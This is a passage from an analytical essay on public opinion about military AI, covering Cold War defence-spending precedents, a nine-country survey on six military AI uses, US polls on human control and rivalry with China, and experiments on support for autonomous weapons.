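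Hartley and Russett found no such reaction, and Wlezien thinks this is because they averaged each year's polls together. Congress usually settles the next year's defence budget in the autumn, and most of the public's reaction shows up in polls by December. A yearly average mixes answers from before and after the decision. This hides the reaction and, he argues, makes politicians look more responsive than they are.

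A deeper problem with both studies is where the public's fear came from. Hartley and Russett tested whether the government systematically manipulated opinion and found no evidence that it did. But Witko (2003), in *Cold war belligerence and U.S. public opinion toward defense spending*, found that the public reacted to changes in American belligerence, not Soviet belligerence. If people disliked Russia more because their own leaders had begun to talk about it more harshly, part of what Wlezien counts as a response to threat was a response to elite cues. Still, leaders did not have complete control. In 1982, public opinion moved sharply against higher defence spending while Reagan was asking for it.

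### What carries over to AI

The missile gap is the closest precedent for a race in AI, but AI capabilities are harder to verify. Satellites eventually settled the missile argument because launchers are large and stay where they are, and the number of launchers was a fair guide to military strength. A military AI model can be copied in minutes, and photographs can't show how good it is. Outsiders can test the models that a rival's companies release, which they couldn't do with Soviet missiles, but those tests reveal little about what the rival's army has built from them. Private firms have also picked up Khrushchev's habit of exaggeration, since they can raise money by overstating what their own systems can do and win government contracts by overstating what a rival's can. McElroy's distinction applies here too. A Chinese lead on some test of AI ability would be a gap in models, and showing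 that it was also a gap in defence would take further argument.

People fought Sentinel because the army announced that the missiles would go near their houses. Software for choosing targets has no local site for residents to oppose. Residents can block data centres, but many of these serve mostly civilian customers, and the residents may care only about noise and electricity bills. If they win, the company can build elsewhere and the military can run the same model there, much as the government moved the interceptors from the suburbs to the missile silos.

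A freeze on AI would be harder to define than the nuclear freeze. Forsberg's proposal named testing, production and deployment, and governments could at least try to observe each of them. Producing software is little more than copying it, and a laboratory may test the same model for both civilian and military purposes. The nuclear freeze was popular because the other side would stop too and could be checked, a condition that is difficult to meet with AI.

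The campaign against lethal autonomous weapons more closely resembles the landmine campaign. It has a simple moral objection and the sympathy of many governments, and UN talks are moving slowly. Those governments could write a treaty outside the UN talks, as Canada and its partners did for landmines. But a mine leaves evidence in the ground and in the victim's body, whereas a person wounded in an air strike usually cannot know whether software chose the target. Armies also gave up mines where they thought they could manage without them. If commanders come to see autonomous weapons as essential, a treaty will probably attract mainly states that had no plans to build them.

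Unlike most missile makers, AI companies face pressure from civilian customers and from staff, such as the Google employees who protested in 2018. Ordinary users have also experienced the technology and its mistakes first-hand, although a chatbot's errors, such as invented quotations, may not show how a targeting system would fail.

The thermostatic response is the hardest mechanism to transfer to military AI, because it requires the public to know what the government is doing. Wlezien found that people reacted to decisions on the total defence budget, which the news reports every year. They did not reliably react to spending on crime, foreign aid or space, and for most individual social programmes they responded only to the overall level of social spending. He suggests that they had too little information about the details. Military AI is a detail of this kind, spread across software contracts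 and cloud services inside a much larger budget. Spending is also a poor measure of how the military uses AI, because the Pentagon could let a model that already summarises reports begin to recommend targets, and the budget might not change.

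## What surveys find about military AI, China and the pace of development

Wlezien could test how the public reacts to defence budgets because American pollsters had asked the same spending question for years. Questions about military AI are more recent, and many don't distinguish between its uses. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues is better designed than most because it covered six uses separately, so respondents could approve of one and reject another.

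### Six uses in nine countries

The polling firm Ipsos ran the survey online in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand, so readers can tell which results they predicted and which surprised them. Respondents rated how appropriate each use was, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involve lethal force and three do not, and within each group the machine does progressively more on its own. The average ratings in seven of the countries were:

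| What the AI does | UK | Finland | US | Italy | Spain | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.04 | 5.22 | 5.19 | 5.30 | 5.40 | 5.50 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.02 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.20 | 5.33 | 5.47 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.98 | 4.99 | 5.14 | 5.21 | 5.36 | 5.52 |
| Identifies potential targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.93 | 4.85 | 5.04 | 5.22 | 5.38 | 5.41 |
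| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.58 | 4.83 | 4.93 | 5.12 | 5.28 | 5.40 |
| Destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.22 | 4.31 | 4.65 | 4.87 | 5.06 | 4.98 |

In all nine countries, people rated non-lethal uses higher on average than lethal ones and gave their lowest rating to a machine that kills without human intervention. Americans rated an AI that identifies targets about the same as one that suggests attacks during a battle, but rated one that acts alone half a point lower. British and Finnish ratings fell at both steps.

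Identifying targets for air strikes is the use closest to what Maven does, and respondents in every country in the table rated it mildly favourably. But respondents were not told how long a person would spend checking each target, so they may have pictured an analyst carefully studying photographs.

Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. This matters for the bottom row, where every average looks clearly positive if the midpoint is 3.5. With the correct midpoint, the Americans and Finns are only slightly in favour of the autonomous system and the British are slightly against it. The researchers do describe the British average of 3.89 as below the midpoint, which is true only if the midpoint is 4. With 767 British respondents, the margin of error is about 0.14, so that average is hard to distinguish from neutral.

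People disagreed with each other, so the average near the middle doesn't mean that most were lukewarm. In the United States, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.97 for the autonomous system. It would have been 2 if Americans had divided equally among all seven answers.

The question's wording probably made the autonomous system sound more acceptable than many real or planned weapons would. It described a "defence system" that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield", which could mean a gun that shoots down drones. It did not mention people dying or civilians nearby. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition on principle.

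In the same survey, Americans strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with an average of 6.05 out of 7. Yet they gave an average of 4.31 to a machine that appears to make such decisions. In Spain the two averages were 6.09 and 4.87. Opponents and supporters of such machines could therefore both cite the survey accurately. Some respondents may have thought that an officer who switches on a defensive system is still in control of it. Others may have agreed with a principle that sounded good and then made an exception for their own army.

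About 12% of respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". The share was 28.5% in France and 6.6% in China. Older people, women and people with less education were more likely to give no rating, and so were those who objected on principle to lethal autonomy or saw little benefit in AI. The averages in the table probably overstate support somewhat because they leave these people out.

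### Which other views go with support

Jungherr and colleagues also estimated how support for military AI, averaged over all six uses, varies with people's other opinions. They compared people of the same age, sex and education who differed in one opinion but shared the rest. They measured each opinion on its own scale from 1 to 7.

| One point higher on the scale for | Difference in support |
|---|---|
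| AI's benefits to society | +0.45 |
| Hawkishness (acceptance of military force) | +0.17 |
| AI's risks to society | +0.10 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.10 |
| Opposition on principle to lethal autonomy | −0.01 |
| Trust in major powers | −0.02 |

Two people who differ by three points on AI's benefits, but agree on everything else, would therefore differ by about 1.35 points in their support for military AI (3 × 0.45). That is more than the 0.91-point gap between Americans' ratings of the most and least acceptable uses. A three-point difference in hawkishness corresponds to a difference in support of only about half a point.

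The researchers attribute this to most people knowing AI from daily life and carrying that impression over to the armed forces. If so, a run of embarrassing chatbot failures could reduce support for the Pentagon using AI even for something as mild as reading satellite images. But the survey measured opinion at one point in time, so it can't show that changing someone's mind about chatbots would change their mind about military AI. People who trust institutions in general might like both. Also, one of the four questions about AI's benefits asked whether it would help governments manage crises, which is close to asking about military use.

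People worried about AI's risks were slightly more supportive of its military use, although the researchers had predicted that they would oppose it. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that this reflects a security dilemma, in which people who think AI is dangerous also think their country cannot leave it to its enemies. Alternatively, people who see large risks may consider AI important and expect large benefits too, perhaps because they know more about it. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

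Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. This habit would push most of the coefficients upwards, including the one for confidence in the international order, which was also positive when the researchers had expected it to be negative. The Taiwanese averages give some reason to suspect this, because respondents agreed both that Taiwan should use every means, including military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31) and that military force is never justified (5.48). If the habit is common, it may also hide some of the effect of opposition to lethal autonomy, because the strongest opponents choose high numbers too.

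That opposition did affect support for the autonomous system when the researchers analysed it separately. People with stronger objections on principle were clearly less supportive, although their general view of AI's benefits still mattered about four times as much. For the three non-lethal uses, people with stronger objections tended to be slightly more supportive. Campaigners who persuade people that machines must never decide to kill may therefore not turn them against Maven.

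Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries; the rest was among people within the same country. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. In Britain and the United States, support was higher among people who trusted the United States. Trust in China was not clearly related to support anywhere, even in Taiwan and the United States. This counts against the view that fear of China explains American support, but the survey asked whether China behaves responsibly in the world, which people can judge without thinking about the weapons it is building.

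### Human control in American polls

American polls mostly ask about the last use in the table. Morning Consult polled Americans for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, on 25 February 2026, three days before the war with Iran began. Its *Flash Survey* (2026) found that 79% thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The share was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. The survey also found that 75% of Americans thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight.

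An army could address the "not yet" objection with better test results, but "always" leaves no room for persuasion. At least 54% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, since 79% and 75% add up to 154%. After a successful demonstration, they might drop the "not yet" objection and keep the other.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a poll of 2,200 adults, conducted on 6–8 March, in the second week of the war. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and 11% disagreed. But when asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 29% said yes and 57% said no.

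The share of respondents willing to let a machine decide rose from about one in ten to almost three in ten within one questionnaire. The first statement was easy to agree with because the alternative was a war left "entirely" to AI. The second question included the word "ever", and some people who usually want human judgement can imagine an exception, such as a missile arriving too fast for anyone to react. At least 4% of respondents must have agreed with both, not necessarily contradicting themselves.

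Both organisations had policies to argue for, and both chose the questions. The heading of the Morning Consult memo, that the public "demands human control of AI", is a conclusion someone wanted to publicise. This does not make the numbers wrong, and the nine-country study also found strong agreement with the principle of human control. But an organisation can ask only about the part of an issue where the public agrees with it, and neither finding shows what people would give up to keep a human in charge. People would probably be more divided if they had to weigh human approval against the lives of American soldiers.

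Advocacy groups also fund surveys of insiders. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili (2026) reports on a survey of policymakers, military planners and technical experts. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, supported the work. These respondents may influence policy more than the public does, but their answers don't show what voters think.

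### How a rival changes the answer

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), support for building AI-enabled weapons rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them. Strong support rose by 13 points, to 25%. The headline names China, but the article describes the condition only as another country.

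In the game of restraint and racing, fear of falling behind affects a government's choice only if the rival races, and the Gallup respondents behaved similarly. Many apparently answered the first question without considering that other countries might be working on such weapons, though anyone who follows the news could guess that they are. Polls that don't mention a rival may therefore understate how much support a president could win by talking about one. Pollsters could also usefully ask whether Americans would give up these weapons if the rival verifiably did so too.

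The Reagan Institute, the policy arm of Ronald Reagan's presidential foundation, runs a yearly defence survey. In 2025, 27% of Americans called more AI in US military systems a good idea, up from 20% in 2023, according to Liberty Nation's *Five Take Aways From the Reagan National Defense Survey*. Support rose to 38% when respondents heard that experts think AI could give the United States a strategic advantage. They heard no matching statement about experts who expect accidents, so the rise shows that opinions can change, but not what people would think after hearing both sides.

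In 2023, only a fifth of the public called further integration of AI into the military a good idea. However, the Reagan Institute's *Peace Through Strength* reports that year's survey found support for more military spending on advanced technologies such as AI. These results are compatible, since people can want their country to have a technology while feeling nervous about where the military will use it.

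The survey of 4–12 November 2026 covered 2,508 Americans, and Daily Sabah's *Israel loses ground as US opposition to arms shipments surges* (2026) reports that 32% opposed further integrating AI into military systems, up from 24% a year earlier. The rise is too large to be sampling error. The Reagan Institute's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025) put most questions to only half of its sample. If the institute did the same with this question in both years, the margin of error on the change would be about 3.5 points, less than half of the 8-point rise.

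The cause of the rise is less clear. Americans had seen a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and a war in which the military used AI. They had also become less enthusiastic about military matters generally. Between the two surveys, support for more funding for the Golden Dome missile shield and support for greater American engagement abroad each fell by 7 points, and the share with at least some confidence in the armed forces fell by 8. Opposition to military AI may have grown as part of this broader change, though 59% still favoured higher defence spending.

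Opposition rose despite fear of China. In the same survey, 76% were concerned about China's military use of AI, and the share who thought the United States was militarily superior to China fell from 55% to 49%. However, the share who named China as the greatest threat fell from 48% to 36% (Vlădescu, 2026, *Jumătate dintre tineri cred că statul Israel e inamic al SUA*). Much of that fall may reflect growing concern about Iran, since respondents named only one greatest threat and the share who chose Iran rose from 3% to 13%.

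People can worry about Chinese military AI and still oppose more AI in their own forces. Some may think American military AI would provoke China or fail in battle. Others may prefer to respond to a Chinese AI system with more ships.

### Slower, but ahead of China

Americans seem to want AI to develop more slowly, but also to want the United States to develop it faster than China. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They preferred slowing AI down to stopping it completely, which very few wanted. Most also thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. More people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. These views did not closely follow age or party.

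If a majority wants American AI progress to be slower and a majority wants it to be faster than China's, some people must want both. Their views may be consistent, because American progress could slow from its present speed and still be faster than China's.

Consider a voter who believes that American AI is 12 months ahead of Chinese AI. China keeps making a year's progress every year, and she wants the United States to slow down and make only nine months' progress in the same time. The lead then shrinks by three months a year:

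12 − 3 × 4 = 0

If the lead over China is long enough, a voter who wants to slow AI development and stay ahead can have both for almost four years, which might be enough time to write safety rules or negotiate with Beijing. If the lead were only three months, it would be gone within a year and she would have to choose. Experts disagree about the size of the lead, and few voters can have a firm idea of it.

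She might also want both countries to slow down together, which need not shrink the American lead. Or she may want companies to take longer over consumer products while the NSA gets the best cyber defences quickly. In the game of restraint and racing, her vote would count towards both penalties, *p* and *q*.

The answers become hard to reconcile when China refuses to slow down and its systems are close behind. A pollster could ask whether the United States should slow down even if China does not. A president might face that decision, and general questions about pace do not show what respondents would want. The CBS respondents who wanted both things may have disagreed widely about which to choose if they could have only one.

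The public wants to stay ahead in AI, but many people also oppose the construction this requires. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Republicans were split, with 47% calling it bad, compared with 63% of Democrats.

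This matters for the armed forces if Jungherr and colleagues are right that people judge military AI largely by their view of AI in general. As people become more negative about AI, they would then become less willing to let soldiers use it, even if their views on weapons had not changed. The rise in opposition in the Reagan survey fits this account. The evidence is only suggestive, because a difference between optimists and pessimists in one month does not show whether an optimist who becomes a pessimist also becomes less supportive of military AI.

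The choice between "good" and "bad" also hides much ambivalence. In the nine-country survey, Americans scored AI's benefits to society at 4.55 on average and its risks at 5.30, both above the middle of the scale. In the ABC poll, half of respondents said AI was good for them personally, more than said it was good for society.

### What the polls leave out

A strong opinion in a survey does not show salience, or how much the issue matters to the respondent. In the ARI poll, 46% strongly rejected AI weapons that decide on their own to kill, but the pollster had raised the subject and respondents did not have to give up anything to say so. To measure salience, a pollster has to ask an open question about the country's most important problems or make people choose between candidates who differ on several issues at once.

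Many respondents are also judging something they have barely heard of. Mother Jones reports that in a 2026 survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran. The magazine's figures for "only a little" and "nothing at all" cannot both be right, because together with the 8% they total well over 100%. But the 8% is plausible, since governments keep much of the subject secret. Many of the other 92% may form an opinion on AI in targeting only when a pollster asks for one.

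Such opinions are sensitive to wording. Americans have heard far more about the Iran war than about the software used in it, yet polls on the war still produce very different results. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) compares three from November 2026. In the Reagan survey, 45% approved of "the U.S. military actions taken against Iran this year". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 26% approved of the way President Trump was handling Iran. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 25% said going to war had been the right decision. The polls may all be accurate, since someone can approve of the air strikes but disapprove of Trump, but a reader who saw only one would get a misleading picture of public opinion.

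Polls on the danger of AI have the same problem. Mother Jones reports that in a Politico poll, more than 60% of Americans said it was at least moderately likely that AI would kill everyone. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Much of the difference may come from the wording, "moderately likely" in one poll and "high risk" in the other. The published margin of error, usually two or three points, accounts for chance in who was sampled but not for differences in wording.

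A peacetime poll also cannot show what people will accept in a crisis. Opinion shifted within months even on a war people could follow in the news, with approval of the American military action against Iran falling from 54% in June to 45% in November. Disapproval did not always mean wanting the action to stop, since 34% of those who disapproved of it so far supported expanding air and naval operations. Someone who rejects autonomous weapons in peacetime might accept them when her country's ships come under attack, or turn against all military AI after a school is hit. To find out, pollsters would need to ask the same people the same questions before and after such an event.

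Respondents in an authoritarian state may hide opinions that could get them into trouble, which is another reason to treat the Chinese results with caution. Chinese respondents rated their own country 6.17 out of 7 on average for behaving responsibly in the world, while Americans rated the United States 4.64. Some of that gap may reflect self-censorship rather than trust. Parts of the questionnaire also suited China poorly. For example, it asked whether AI would help parties manipulate voters, but China is governed by one party and has no competitive national elections.

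However, the high Chinese ratings of military AI may have explanations other than censorship. People in Taiwan, a democracy, gave almost the same ratings and were almost as unlikely to choose "cannot assess". Chinese respondents also rated AI that destroys enemy units on its own 0.42 points lower than AI that suggests attacks, a larger difference than in Taiwan, Italy or Spain.

Their optimism about AI could explain much of the gap with the United States. They scored its benefits 0.69 points higher than Americans did, which at 0.45 per point would account for about 0.31 of the 0.51-point difference in overall support. This estimate is rough, because Jungherr and colleagues found signs that people in different countries use the rating scale differently, and because people might also feel safer expressing optimism about AI in a country whose government promotes it. Researchers can partly get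 around such caution by asking people how many statements on a list they agree with, without asking which ones. They can then estimate how many people agree with a sensitive statement by comparing answers to lists with and without it.

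## What experiments find about how opinion forms and whether leaders heed it

In a poll, people who fear a rival may also differ from others in age, party or news habits, any of which could explain their support for military AI. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign the texts people read, so the groups start out alike on average, and a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the texts.

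Most participants in these experiments are Americans who answered questions online about hypothetical situations. Researchers have also run such experiments with members of a parliament to see whether politicians change their minds when they learn what voters think.

### Arguments for autonomous weapons

In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz then tested whether arguments for the weapons would reduce that opposition. He put a similar question to several groups of Americans. In the group given no context, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and the rest were unsure. Other groups read that the weapons would protect American troops or would work better than the alternatives. Horowitz (2016) reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that support rose significantly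 when the weapons seemed more necessary.

In a 2025 Gallup poll reported by Axios, 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when the question mentioned another country, but almost half the public remained unpersuaded. Horowitz therefore goes too far when he says, in a quotation in the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that moral qualms "go away" if adversaries already have the technology.

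Carpenter objected to Horowitz's design in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that he had tested only favourable claims. None of his respondents read that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians, though people in her own survey had raised such worries unprompted. Campaigners for a ban cite the Martens Clause, which appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" in the laws of war, and Horowitz had written that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated it. Carpenter replied that he had measured what people would accept when it was useful, whereas conscience means what they think is right.

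Horowitz answered that he left out a version where the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed. He also denied that a question without context is neutral, since someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones whatever they think of autonomy.

His experiment shows that favourable information causes support to rise, but it can't show how far unfavourable information would make it fall. It is also a poor guide to how many people changed their minds. He used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), although their answers without context resembled those in Carpenter's survey. Carpenter says half of the experiment's respondents stayed strongly opposed even after reading the favourable claims. That figure is hard to reconcile with the group given no context, in which only 48% were opposed at all.

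### Errors, responsibility and dignity

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested which worries about autonomous weapons matter most. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. In the story, a commander plans to strike a suspected training camp in a village. Respondents chose between sending a drone whose human pilot picks the target and one whose software does.

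The story had five versions, each read by about 200 people. One gave no information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. In that group only 7% chose the autonomous drone, or about 15 people. The researchers report the effect of the other versions as odds ratios, which can be turned back into shares. A share of 7% means odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075. An odds ratio of 2.01 roughly doubles the odds:

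0.075 × 2.01 ≈ 0.151

0.151 / (1 + 0.151) ≈ 13%

The same steps give the other shares below, which are approximate because the starting figure is rounded.

| What respondents read about mistakes | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 7% |
| Both drones make them equally often | 2.01 | 13% |
| The piloted drone makes somewhat more | 10.24 | 61% |
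| The piloted drone makes many more | 1.24 (could be chance) | 66% |

Almost nine in ten of those who read that the drones were equally accurate chose the human pilot. If mistakes were their only concern, they should have split about evenly. A modest advantage in accuracy was enough for a majority to choose the machine. Many people therefore seem to prefer a human only when the two weapons are equally safe for civilians. About a third still chose the pilot when he was much more likely to hit the wrong people. Some of them may object to the machine on principle, and others may not have believed the numbers.

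People also start with a low opinion of the machine's accuracy. Another 300 Americans guessed, on average, that the risk of misidentification was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. An army could therefore shift opinion somewhat just by persuading people that its system was no less accurate than a human pilot.

In the fifth version, respondents read that the two drones were equally risky and that officers would answer for any unlawful deaths. They chose the autonomous drone about as often as people who read only about the equal risk. Responsibility may still matter, because with groups of 200 the experiment could easily have missed an effect of five percentage points. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to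 choose that drone.

Campaigners often argue that death by algorithm violates human dignity. The researchers could not vary dignity in the experiment, so a month later they asked 836 of the original respondents about it, for instance whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. People who cared more about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many seem to have set the concern aside when the machine made fewer mistakes. In the survey of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two kinds of death, although 41% thought being killed by a computer program was less ethical. Campaigners may do better to argue that it is wrong for a machine to decide than to appeal to dignity.

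Evidence on effectiveness is weaker. Respondents who expected the autonomous drone to be better at completing its mission were more likely to choose it, but the researchers asked about this belief rather than varying it. The analysis also included only about 160 people.

The story gave respondents no way to call off the strike. Even those who rejected both drones had to pick one, so the 61% who chose the autonomous drone may not all want their country to build it. The target was also a group most Americans regard as terrorists, which might have made respondents more tolerant. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Some respondents read about a terrorist group and others about an aggressive state, but the type of enemy made no significant difference. Information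 about targeting errors had a similar effect on opinion in all four countries. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, as they were in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues.

### Moral objections that depend on results

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, classify a person's reasoning by whether she holds her view as a moral conviction and by whether it concerns the weapon itself or what happens when someone uses it, which gives four kinds of reasoning. The assumption that people with practical objections can be persuaded and people with moral ones can't treats these two distinctions as one. The examples in the table are invented.

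| | About the weapon itself | About its results |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | "A machine must never decide to kill." | "It is wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians." |
| No moral conviction | "I'd rather a person decided, but I don't feel strongly." | "Use whichever weapon works." |

The person in the top right corner has a moral objection that good test results could remove. If the machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, her own principle would even give her a reason to want it. Only the person in the top left corner has an objection that better technology could not remove.

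Horowitz and Maxey applied these categories in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents differed in their reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This fits the drone experiment, where it was information about civilians that changed people's choices. But people do not always describe their own reasons accurately. A respondent may say that machines must never kill because it sounds right, then find that she doesn't quite believe it when she learns that the alternative would kill more villagers.

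In a 2013 survey, Carpenter asked people to explain their answers about autonomous weapons in their own words. The vast majority of supporters wanted to protect their own forces, and few mentioned civilians. A government could therefore emphasise soldiers' lives to people already inclined to support the weapons, and accuracy to those with moral doubts.

### Messages about a race with China

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested whether arguments about an arms race change what Americans want. They surveyed about 2,000 adults in June 2018, years before most people had used a chatbot, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing else. The others also read one of three short news articles:

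- A senior official on the National Security Council argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

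On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and investment, and their answers on the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many people do not see the policies as alternatives. Those people may be right, since a country can invest while it negotiates, but the statements did mention each policy's possible downsides.

Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement with investing in military AI by 27%. Their scale measured how strongly people agreed, so the figure is not the share of people who changed sides. The article did not clearly raise support for cooperation. Hawking gave the same warning about war and had little effect, so the warning alone probably does not explain the result. Readers may have trusted Musk more on technology in 2018, or Hawking's appeal to humanity may have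 distracted them from the danger.

The official's call to stay ahead of China also changed little. One explanation is that everyone, including the comparison group, had already read that a race was beginning and that China was spending billions, so the article added little. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether calling the competition a race makes people more willing to join it. Testing that would require a comparison group that read about the same spending without the words "arms race".

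Some of the fear of China may have come from overestimating its AI capability. In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked each respondent to rate one country's AI research. About 52% of those asked about China rated it above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about the United States. Yet one analysis they cite put China's AI capability at about half of America's. They suggested testing whether accurate figures would change opinion.

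A newer experiment, *AI on the Battlefield?*, gives a clearer result on rivals. In this study of 2,500 Americans, support for lethal autonomous weapons rose among people who learned that rivals were already developing them. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, respondents had instead read an official's call for Americans to compete. The results may differ because news of what rivals are doing persuades people better than exhortation. It may also matter that the newer study asked about a specific kind of weapon rather than "AI military capabilities", and that by then respondents knew more about AI and had seen the world grow less stable.

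Support also rose when the countries developing the weapons were allies. The study attributes its findings to security concerns, but few Americans fear an attack by Britain. People may dislike falling behind any country, or they may take an ally's decision as a sign that the weapons are acceptable. How much more news about rivals raises support than news about allies does is a reasonable measure of fear. If the difference is small, much of the support that seems to come from fear of China has another cause.

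Competition from other countries did not affect support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This result fits the game of restraint and racing, in which fear of falling behind matters only if the rival races. A president who emphasizes a rival's progress might therefore win support for building autonomous weapons without losing support for a treaty.

In *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford dissertation, Singer (2024) studied three publics caught up in contests over technology. In Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, people became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition from an adversary. In Britain, people choosing technologies to buy favoured those from friendly countries.

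Singer's third case is Israel after it introduced Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. His evidence came partly from a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher determine who is exposed to a threat. Israelis responded hawkishly to threats even though the system had made them much safer. If the same is true elsewhere, better AI defences would not necessarily make a public less afraid of a rival or more willing to accept limits. However, none of the three cases directly concerns military AI, and people in Israel and Taiwan face more immediate threats than most Americans do.

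### Whether legislators respond

All these experiments show how messages affect the public. Tomz and colleagues tested whether public opinion, in turn, affects leaders. They asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a military crisis and randomly varied what the legislators read about public opinion. Those who read that the public favoured using force were more willing to use it.

This is stronger evidence of responsiveness than a match between policy and polls, because the researchers decided what the public appeared to want. Neither events nor the legislators' own speeches could have produced the difference. But the sample had to be small, because Israel's parliament has only 120 seats. The crisis was imaginary, and politicians may like to appear responsive when researchers are asking. The researchers also told them what the public thought, so they did not have to commission a poll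 or guess.

Tomz and colleagues ran separate experiments on selection, in which voters in Israel and the United States judged parties or candidates whose positions varied at random. Security policy influenced their choices about as much as economic policy did. But the researchers told voters each candidate's security position, which real campaigns often fail to do.

A decision to let a weapon choose its own targets is far less visible than a war, and a legislator may expect no political consequences for ignoring public opinion on it. Researchers could test this by telling some legislators that 45% of voters oppose autonomous weapons and others that 75% do, then asking whether they would fund such a weapon. They could also vary the share of voters they describe as caring enough to switch parties over the issue, which would show whether legislators respond to what people prefer or only to how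 much they care.

An experiment on legislators alone also cannot show who shaped public opinion. If a defence minister had persuaded voters to support autonomous weapons by announcing that a rival had them, a parliament that then funded them would still count as responsive.

### How firm the objection is

Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because people have had decades to form a view of them. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment in 2013 in which the United States could attack a laboratory in Syria with either conventional or nuclear weapons. In one version, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to destroy the laboratory but would kill 25,000 civilians, compared with 100 for the conventional strike. According to figures a reader quoted from the article in a comment on Duck of Minerva, 39% of respondents still preferred the nuclear strike and 52% were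 willing to approve it.

If an advantage can weaken the aversion to nuclear weapons that much, the newer objection to autonomous weapons is unlikely to be stronger. At least 13% of respondents would also have approved a strike they would not have chosen themselves. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka measured only which drone people preferred, so far more people may accept a commander's decision to use the autonomous drone than the 7% who chose it when given no information about risk.

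Other experiments on weapons suggest that the aversion does not disappear. When Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein repeated the nuclear study with different numbers of civilian deaths, willingness to use the bomb depended heavily on that number. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) describes an experiment that varied the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the strike's effectiveness all at once. Civilian deaths mattered most and effectiveness mattered too, but Americans still judged strikes partly by the type of weapon itself.

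The objection to autonomous killing looks similar. It is strong when nobody claims that the weapons have an advantage, but it weakens for many people when they hear about a rival or about greater accuracy. The accuracy argument may be the more damaging one for campaigners, because someone who believes that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians has a reason to oppose any ban, while someone who fears a rival could still support a treaty. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka advise campaigners to combine the argument about accidents with the moral one, since better technology could undermine the accident argument if it is used alone.

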